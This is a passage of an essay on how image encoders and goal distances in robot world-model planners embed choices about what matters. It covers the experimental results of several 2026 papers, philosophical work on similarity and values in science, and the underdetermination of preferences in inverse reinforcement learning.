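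| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 80.7 → 74.7 | 63.3 → 28.0 | 82.7 → 44.7 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 86.0 → 84.0 | 78.7 → 77.3 | 80.0 → 81.3 |

The additional training made the planner much more robust on the cube task but much less robust on the two-room and reaching tasks. For the two-room task, Zeng and colleagues point out that they supervised only the dot's position, which left the encoding of the rest of the scene unconstrained. That can't be the whole explanation, because robustness also collapsed on the reaching task, where the supervision covered the joints' positions and speeds and the distance from fingertip to target. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so another training run might give a different pattern.

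The appearance changes in training shifted brightness and colour uniformly across the image. An encoder that learns to ignore those shifts may not ignore a gradient across the image. Similarly, the theorem on content and style covers only changes that occur within training pairs.

### Ignoring what makes no difference to the future

A designer could avoid listing appearance changes by asking which differences affect what happens next. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, added a small trainable encoder on top of the frozen one in DINO-WM, reducing each image patch from 384 numbers to 32. They based its training on *bisimulation*, which treats two states as equivalent if they earn the same rewards and lead to equivalent futures. For two encodings $w$ and $w'$ with actions $a$ and $a'$, training reduces

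$$\big(\lVert w-w'\rVert-\gamma\,\lVert T(w,a)-T(w',a')\rVert\big)^2,$$

where $T$ is the predictor and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1.

Toso and colleagues left out the rewards to avoid specifying a task in advance, but without rewards the rule no longer distinguishes any states. Suppose the greatest distance between two states is $M$. The rule makes every distance equal to $\gamma$ times an average of later distances, so none can exceed $\gamma M$, and $M$ must be zero. Toso and colleagues acknowledge that the rule permits this collapse, and they prevent it by requiring a minimum variance in every direction except the one that varies most, which in their images mainly carried the background. When they required it in every direction, the encoder still separated identical states with different backgrounds.

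That exception therefore largely determines what the procedure ignores. It rests on the designers' judgement that the largest source of variation is irrelevant. If the lamp caused most of the variation in photographs of the table, the same procedure would tend to discard information about the lamp, even if the operator wanted the light changed.

Toso and colleagues tested the planners on a maze, with 50 start and goal pairs per condition. They also trained a version of DINO-WM with altered backgrounds in 40 percent of its data. The success rates below follow from the rates and relative losses they report.

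| Maze at test time | DINO-WM | DINO-WM, varied backgrounds | JEPA-Bisim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80% | 82% | 78% |
| Slight change | 72% | 82% | 80% |
| Colour gradient | 60% | 82% | 76% |
| Large colour change | 56% | 68% | 86% |
| Large colour gradient | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Moving coloured dots | 78% | 82% | 82% |

JEPA-Bisim kept its success rate under every change. Its apparent improvement from 78 to 86 percent is a difference of four attempts. Both versions of DINO-WM use the same frozen encoder, and so the same goal distance, but varied training data raised success under the ordinary gradient from 60 to 82 percent (middle column). Much of the drop in success without varied data must therefore have come from a predictor that had never seen such backgrounds, rather than from a goal distance that counted the background as part of the goal.

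For a second task, pushing a T-shaped block, Toso and colleagues trained both models on only 1,000 samples. JEPA-Bisim's robustness came with a lower success rate on the original background, 36 percent against 48 percent for DINO-WM. Averaged over the five changes, JEPA-Bisim succeeded more often, at about 33 percent against 25.

### Naming the object that matters

In *World Models with Configurable Perception*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use an encoder that takes an image and a short phrase in which the user states what matters, such as "red ball". They added up to eight moving copies of the target object, in other colours, to each training scene. They then trained the encoder to match, from the crowded image and the phrase, DINOv2's encoding of a clean image that contained only the named object and its setting. The same crowded image appeared with different phrases, each with its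 own clean image.

The table gives success rates for planners trained and tested with the same number of added objects. The planner with plain DINOv2 is the closest comparison to the configurable one because only their encoders differ.

| Task | Added objects | LeWorldModel | Plain DINOv2 | Configurable encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing two rooms | 0 | 100.0% | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| Crossing two rooms | 8 | 40.7% | 52.7% | 94.0% |
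| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0 | 81.3% | 58.7% | 49.3% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 8 | 6.0% | 4.0% | 36.0% |
| Moving a cube | 0 | 80.7% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| Moving a cube | 8 | 52.7% | 53.3% | 68.0% |

On the cube task, random movements succeed 53.3 percent of the time, so with eight added scenes the other two planners were no better than chance. The configurable encoder did worse than both at pushing the block when there was nothing to ignore. In the crowded scenes, it had the advantage of being given the target's name, which the other planners could not receive.

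A further test changed only the phrase, keeping the same scenes, goal images and trained networks. When the phrase named one of the other objects, average success fell from 67.8 to 31.6 percent, close to the 29.1 percent that random movements achieve. This is the most direct evidence that a goal photograph can leave the goal ambiguous. In the other experiments, the benchmark defines one correct outcome, so an encoder that leads the arm elsewhere is inaccurate. Here, either ball could have been the intended one, and the phrase specified which. That choice depends on the user's purpose, but it is hardly a moral question.

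The user's phrase only partly determines what counts as relevant. Shen and colleagues chose what stayed in every clean image, such as the walls, the pusher and the marked goal area, and their phrases could select objects only by colour. For photographs of real scenes, they left much of this choice to another AI model, which used a description of the task to identify the relevant objects and propose irrelevant ones for an image editor to add. Encoders trained on the resulting image pairs carried less information about the added objects and nearly as much about the relevant ones, but Shen and colleagues did not test these encoders in a planner.

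### Learning the goal cost

Changing how the planner compares encodings can also help, without changing the encoder. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) studied LeWorldModel on the two-room task. A linear readout recovered the dot's position almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.992), but the squared distance to the goal's encoding correlated with the true distance at only 0.426. Beyond about 120 units, the squared distance decreased as the true distance grew, so moving away from the goal could lower the planner's cost.

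Singh also found that a distance measure learned from the number of frames between two images led to better plans than a position readout, even though it predicted straight-line distance less accurately, with a correlation of 0.819 against 0.990. The learned measure did so because it assigned a 24 percent higher value to crossing the dividing wall, while the squared goal distance assigned a 4 percent lower one.

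Mylonas and Spyropoulos's network transforms the encodings just before the comparison. For an earlier image $e$ on a route, a later image $l$ and a goal $g$, training reduces

$$\max\{0,\; m + c(l,g) - c(e,g)\},$$

where $c$ is the learned cost and $m$ is a margin. The loss is zero once the later image is cheaper by at least $m$. Mylonas and Spyropoulos started the ball near each goal, where the original distance already worked, and used the improved cost to collect successful routes from farther away. Most of the gain in the doorway task came from goals in the opposite room, where successes rose from 6 to 24 out of 25. In a U-shaped maze, total successes rose from 41 to 48 out of 50. When they moved the wall and the doorway without retraining, the learned cost put 85.8 percent of pairs of positions in the right order, compared with 71.9 percent for the original distance.

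Which routes count depends on how people define success, and in both tasks success means that the ball has reached a certain position. The experiments therefore show that a learned cost can account for walls, but they don't test whether the learned cost would ignore a lamp.

Sommer and Schilling use recorded movements to learn an estimate of how many steps remain before the goal. They learn it separately because, as they prove, even perfect prediction does not determine which of two goals is nearer. With LeWorldModel and the cross-entropy method, replacing the goal distance with this estimate raised success from 13.3 to 73.0 percent on two-room goals 100 steps away. On a reaching task with a tight tolerance, the same replacement lowered success from 80.3 to 63.3 percent, perhaps because a step count distinguishes poorly between small errors near the goal.

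Measuring cost in steps also sets the relative weight of errors in different factors. Suppose the recorded arm took 10 steps to slide the cube 5 centimetres and 30 steps to change the light by 200 lux. The lighting error would then count three times as much as the cube's, because the dimmer takes longer to turn.

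## From the theorems to the claim that no visual goal is value-free

In its strong form, the claim is that choosing an encoder is a value judgement that applies to every goal photograph. The theorems do not establish this by themselves. A full argument needs five premises:

1. Images alone do not determine the encoder.
2. A planner that minimises a goal distance gives every difference between two scenes some weight, even if that weight is zero.
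3. With different weights, the planner can bring about different states and count each of them as a success.
4. People have to live with the state that the planner brings about.
5. A choice is a value judgement if the facts leave it open and it affects people.

It would follow that anyone who chooses an encoder for image goals makes a value judgement.

The first two premises are mathematical. Locatello and colleagues proved the first premise for the axes, assuming independent factors and an unrestricted mixing function. For weights and discards it is obvious, because a designer can multiply a coordinate by a thousand, or drop it, without changing the training images. The second premise is close to a definition. A goal distance does not have to discard anything, because it can give every factor a positive weight.

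The third premise is partly mathematical and partly empirical. Two distances with different exchange rates always rank some pair of states in opposite orders, but only experiments can show how often such pairs come up in a robot's work. The evidence is mixed. In a simulated cube task, an encoder placed a failed attempt closer to the goal than a successful one, but in other simulated tasks, learned weights barely improved on equal ones. The fourth premise is also empirical, and it is false for an arm that exists only in a simulator. The fifth is philosophical, and theorems and experiments about encoders cannot settle it.

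### Counting shared properties

Philosophers had reached something like the first two premises long before image encoders existed, by asking what makes two things similar. In 1969 Satosi Watanabe published a theorem that raises a problem for a natural answer, that similar things share many properties. He called it the theorem of the ugly duckling because it seems to imply that a duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

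In the example of the table with the cube and the lamp, there are four kinds of scene, depending on whether the cube is on the mark and whether the light matches the photograph: the goal (both are right), A (only the light is right), B (only the cube is right) and C (both are wrong). A *predicate* is anything that is true or false of a scene, so each predicate amounts to a list of the kinds it is true of. Four kinds give 16 possible lists. If a predicate is true of both the goal and A, its list must include those two and may or may not include B and C, so there are four such predicates. There are also four that are true of both the goal and C.

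| True of the goal and A | True of the goal and C |
|---|---|
| The light is right | The cube and the light are both right or both wrong |
| The light is right or the cube is on the mark | The cube is on the mark or the light is wrong |
| The light is right or the cube is off the mark | The light is right or the cube is off the mark |
| Always true | Always true |

With $n$ kinds of scene, any two share $2^{n-2}$ predicates, so by this count a scene that is wrong in both respects is as similar to the goal as a scene wrong in only one.

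Most people would object that "both right or both wrong" is not a real property of a scene. In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson examines several ways of responding to this objection. One is to count only some properties, but he argues that many well-motivated restrictions fail. For example, David Armstrong's theory allows "red and square" but not "red or square" or "not red". Blumson argues that it would leave each thing with at most one property, so no two things would resemble each other. Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are.

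Naturalness and importance have different consequences for the fifth premise. If some properties are more natural than others regardless of what anyone wants, then preferring them is a judgement of fact. Simon and colleagues' proposal that separate concepts move the image at right angles tries to identify such properties. But naturalness could at best favour position and brightness over their sum and difference. It is hard to see how it could determine the relative importance of position and brightness, such as how many lux matter as much as a centimetre.

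The scrambled coordinates of the 2019 proof look artificial because their definition mixes position and brightness, but someone who started with the scrambled coordinates would have to define the cube's position as a mixture of those. Nelson Goodman had made the same point about colour words. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and people first examine it before a certain date, or if it is blue and they do not examine it before then. This definition seems contrived because it mentions a date, but a speaker who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would also need a date to define "green". Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) proves a general theorem that covers both grue and the ugly duckling.

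### Goodman on similarity and Mitchell on bias

Goodman also gave a version of the ugly duckling count in his essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, which appeared in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020). He considered weighting properties by importance, but objected that importance depends on the context and on people's interests. At an airport, a bystander may judge which suitcases are most alike by their shape and colour, the pilot by their weight, and the passengers by who owns them and where they are going. In another example, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid and a third holds water with red food colouring. The first two look most alike because both liquids are colourless, but a thirsty person would group the first with the third.

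Even on a single scale, we can measure similarity in more than one way. Goodman asks whether middle C is more like the D next to it or the C an octave higher. Similarly, a change in brightness from 800 to 1,000 lux is larger than one from 100 to 200 if we measure the difference, but smaller if we measure the ratio.

Goodman compares similarity to motion, which also makes sense only relative to a frame of reference. But he thinks that, unlike "motion", the word "similar" becomes unnecessary once we specify the respect in which two things are similar. If the operator says he wants the cube at 40 centimetres, the arm can measure the cube's position without comparing the scene to a photograph.

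Psychologists have resisted the conclusion that similarity is useless. *Similarity After Goodman* (2011) uses two later theories, one based on shared features and one on distances in a space, to argue that Goodman's critique contains real insights but does not justify abandoning similarity. *Respects for Similarity* argues that if human perception fixed similarity rigidly, Goodman would be right that the explanation lies in the constraints built into perception, but psychologists could still use "similarity" as shorthand for similarity under those constraints. The paper argues that human similarity is often flexible. A frozen encoder is closer to the rigid case, since its distances are definite and its training explains them.

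Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that learning from examples requires an inductive bias, meaning some reason to prefer one rule to another when both fit the examples. Suppose a program has to learn which of the four kinds of scene count as success, and has been given only two examples: the goal, which counts, and A, which does not. Four of the 16 possible rules fit those examples. Two of the four count B as a success and two do not, and the same is true of C. Without an inductive bias, the program has no basis for classifying B or C. More examples would settle only the cases they cover.

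A bias of this kind need not be a value. The designer might have built the program to favor the rule "success means that the light is right and the cube is on the mark" because they believe the operator meant this, and that belief is either true or false.

### The value-free ideal and inductive risk

Philosophers of science have long debated whether the assumptions that fill such gaps must include values. According to the *value-free ideal*, social, ethical and political values may influence which questions scientists study, but not which conclusions they draw from the evidence. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson traces the usual version to Thomas Kuhn's list of qualities that make a theory good: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Philosophers call these *epistemic* values because they are supposed to lead to truth. As Heather Douglas points out, the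 ideal therefore permits some values in drawing conclusions, but only epistemic ones.

Richard Rudner challenged the ideal in 1953 with the argument from *inductive risk*. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argues that how strong is enough depends on "how serious a mistake would be", typically in an ethical sense. In Johnson's version of his example, a manufacturer should demand stronger evidence of soundness for a seat belt buckle than for a trouser buckle. Douglas adds that scientists speak with authority, so they also have to consider how others will act on what they say.

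The arm faces a simple case of this when it has to decide whether the cube is on the mark. Suppose it thinks this is true with probability $q$. Stopping too early has a cost $C_s$, and continuing unnecessarily has a cost $C_c$. Stopping is the better choice if

$$q > \frac{C_s}{C_s + C_c}.$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the arm should stop once $q$ exceeds 0.5. If stopping too early is nine times as bad as the other mistake, the arm should wait until $q$ exceeds 0.9. Photographs of the table provide evidence about $q$ but can't show how bad either mistake would be.

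Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses, because they could report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this, and answered that whoever reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Defenders of the value-free ideal respond that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting anything. Johnson leaves the dispute open, but argues that even if these defenders are right, their defense would apply to few algorithms, because most go on to classify cases or make predictions that people act on.

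An encoder that output the cube's position, the lamp's brightness and the uncertainty of each would resemble Jeffrey's scientist. A goal distance differs because it combines the errors into one number and the arm acts on that number. Inductive risk therefore applies more directly to the distance than to the encoder.

### Johnson's case and its main critic

Johnson asks whether even an engineer with no selfish motives could design an algorithm free of values. She sets aside imaginary algorithms with no connection to real use, which amounts to accepting the fourth premise as a condition. She relies on inductive risk and on Helen Longino's argument that nobody can cleanly separate epistemic values from other kinds. She finds two versions of Longino's argument.

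In the first, the choice between epistemic values itself needs justification. Kuhn lists consistency with accepted theories as one such value, but a feminist scientist may prefer novel theories because the accepted ones have hidden or excused the oppression of women. Johnson argues that either preference will rest partly on social aims.

In the second, an epistemic value takes on the values of the society where people apply it. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. Twenty years later, research on driving showed that women had been taking nearly twice as much as they should. She attributes the mistake to a preference for simplicity in a society that treats men as the standard case. But the assumption that one dose suits everyone was also factually wrong, as data eventually showed. The case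 is better evidence that values affect which assumptions people check than that simplicity is itself a social value.

Johnson's example of COMPAS, a program that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is closer to the problem of weights. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was almost twice as likely to wrongly label black defendants as future criminals as it was white defendants. Researchers then proved that three reasonable standards of fairness cannot in general all hold at once: equal accuracy, equal rates of false alarms and equal rates of missed cases across groups. The proof does not show which standard to give up, just as no proof about encoders determines how much weight to give the cube relative to the lamp.

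Tom Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, argues that it is too hasty to conclude that values must decide whatever the data leave open. Designers often decide it using a belief about the subject matter. His example is a neural network from 1989 that read handwritten digits. Its designers, Yann LeCun and colleagues, built in the assumption that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting elsewhere too. They adopted this inductive bias because they believed it was true of shapes and would make the network more accurate.

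Sterkenburg makes a similar reply to Ravit Dotan, who bases her argument on the "no free lunch" theorems, by which every learning method does badly on some possible problems. Dotan infers that accuracy alone cannot select a hypothesis, and that values are natural candidates to help. Sterkenburg answers that a designer can select one for the sake of accuracy, using assumptions about the problem at hand. He adds that if we demand an ultimate justification for those assumptions and there is none, values could not provide one either.

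Sterkenburg nevertheless agrees with part of Johnson's conclusion. LeCun and colleagues trained their network to reduce squared error because the number of misread digits is unsuitable for their optimisation method, though nothing about handwriting required that substitute. Sterkenburg thinks such practical choices are inevitable, but leaves open whether to call them values. He also doubts that one can cleanly separate the design of a learning algorithm from earlier decisions about what it is for, and he doesn't try to refute the argument from inductive risk.

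In the table example, the assumption that the cube and the lamp vary independently is like the assumption about shapes, but an exchange rate between the cube and the lamp is like it only if the rate describes what some person wants.

### Four objections

An encoder that loses no information discards nothing, so not every encoder embodies a judgement about what matters. If the encoder outputs position and brightness and the operator chooses how to weight them, very little of that judgement is in the encoder. But a planner that uses the encoder's own distances is already using weights, because those distances contain them. The judgement is then in the distance, and somebody still has to make it or leave it to chance.

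There are also choices that look like mere conventions but affect the outcome. One is how the planner combines differences from the goal. Suppose state D is off by 3 units in the cube alone, and state E is off by 2 units in both the cube and the lamp. If the planner adds up absolute differences, D is closer to the goal, at 3 against 4. If it adds up squared differences, E is closer, at 8 against 9. Developers have used both rules, and an engineer might pick either one out of habit. Other conventions are harmless, such as whether the cube's coordinate runs from left to right or from right to left, provided that the software is consistent.

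Sterkenburg, following the philosopher Zina Ward, distinguishes between values being someone's *reason* for a choice and a choice *affecting* something that people value. The engineer's habit may affect the operator without reflecting any view about lamps, so it need not be a value judgement. The same is true when random initialisation determines which factor a small encoder drops. The fifth premise is too broad because it counts every choice with such effects as a value judgement. We can still criticise an engineer who never checked the effects, but for carelessness rather than for holding the wrong values.

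The next objection is that the user can simply state what matters. Shen and colleagues' planner, which takes a phrase such as "red ball", shows that this works to some extent, but it works only for things that the encoder has kept and the phrases can express. Where it does work, the designer must correctly capture what the operator wants, which is a matter of fact, so the strong form of the claim fails for that designer.

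Suppose, however, that a colleague is reading at the same table. The operator wants the cube on the mark and doesn't care about the lamp, but the colleague needs the light. Knowing more about what each of them wants would not determine how much each wish should count. A designer who sets those weights for them makes a value judgement in the full sense. This example gives the strong form of the claim its best support, because the problem is a conflict between people rather than a gap in the data.

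The general claim that every representation is biased carries almost no information, and no goal is value-free in the trivial sense that a goal expresses what somebody wants. It is more useful to describe the bias of a particular encoder. One encoder may treat a difference of one centimetre as equivalent to 20 lux and another may treat it as equivalent to 100, and a person can compare both figures with what the operator would accept. This comparison is worth making even if independently trained encoders converge, since they could all converge on an exchange rate that the operator would reject.

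### Neutral for a purpose

The example of the operator and his colleague also supports the weaker claim that no goal distance can rank states correctly for every purpose. In state A only the cube is off, by 5 centimetres, and in state B only the light is off, by 200 lux. The operator prefers B and the colleague prefers A. A goal distance must place A closer to the goal, place B closer, or place them equally far away, and none of these matches both preferences.

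This argument doesn't depend on the 2019 theorem, because it would hold even if photographs determined the true factors completely. The two people already agree about where the cube is and how bright the lamp is, so using identifiability theorems to make an encoder more accurate cannot resolve this kind of disagreement.

The argument also allows an encoder and its distance to be neutral between certain purposes in certain situations. If the available states rank the same way under every purpose in a group, a single distance can serve them all. Someone who wants the cube on the mark for a photograph and someone who wants it there for a measurement can share an encoder. If the lamp is fixed at the right brightness, the operator and the colleague can share one too. Engineers can test for this neutrality by checking whether the ranking ever differs between the purposes.

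### Inferring preferences from behaviour

If the weights should match what the operator wants, a machine might try to learn them by watching him. This approach, called *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers a person's *reward function* (a score for each action in each situation) from their behavior. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a result about this approach that closely resembles the 2019 theorem.

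They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the person's wants into behaviour and includes all their biases and mistakes. The behaviour is $\pi = p(R)$. An observer who knows $\pi$ perfectly still cannot work out $R$, because for any reward function there is some planner that produces the same behaviour. Suppose the operator always slides the cube to the mark and never touches the lamp. He may want the cube there and act sensibly, or he may want nothing and act from habit. He may even want the cube anywhere but the mark and always choose the worst way of getting what he wants.

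The last explanation is the most instructive. For any planner $p$, define an opposite planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R),$$

so reversing both the wants and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. The rival models of the photographs have the same structure, since a change in the mixing function cancels the scrambling of the factors. In both cases an observer sees only the combined effect of two unknowns, so more data of the same kind cannot help.

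A preference for simple explanations helps less with behaviour than with images. It gives a learner some reason to reject the scrambled model of the photographs, but little reason to reject an explanation that reverses both a person's wants and his planner, since the reversal adds only two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and show that the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. Explanations such as "he wants nothing and acts from habit" are close to the simplest possible, because they need little beyond a description of the behaviour.

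These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that an explanation people would find sensible is more complex than the simplest ones. They support this with informal evidence, such as the fact that cultures and individuals differ on what counts as rational.

They conclude that a machine needs *normative assumptions*, or assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these. They describe the result as an instance of David Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. But they note that people often agree about what others want and what mistakes they make, so they must already share many such assumptions.

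Once someone fixes a model of how wants lead to behaviour, the problem becomes much more like identifying factors from sessions or pairs. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) defines a reward as determined *up to* a set of transformations if two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when some transformation in the set turns one into the other. Some ambiguities are harmless, such as adding a constant to every reward. Observing a perfectly rational person in more environments can remove others, much as extra sessions at the table reveal a rotation. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers have known about the ambiguity since Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first stated the problem formally in 2000.

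An observer could estimate the exchange rate at the table with a simple model in which the operator usually chooses the state he prefers and chooses at random when he is indifferent. If he picks A and B equally often, then 5 centimetres matter as much to him as 200 lux, or 40 lux per centimetre. But if he often fails to notice the lamp, the same choices understate how much he would care about the light if he did notice it. The observer has to decide whether the operator's inattention is a mistake or a sign of what he wants.

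The analogy is weakest in how the ambiguity can be resolved and what happens if it isn't. Someone can push the cube and see that the lamp stays the same, but no similar test of behaviour separates the operator's wants from his mistakes. Asking him doesn't avoid the problem, because his answer is also behaviour that somebody has to interpret. If the ambiguity remains, a planner that matches the goal photograph exactly in scrambled coordinates still puts the cube on the mark, but a machine that has reversed the operator's wants would keep it off.
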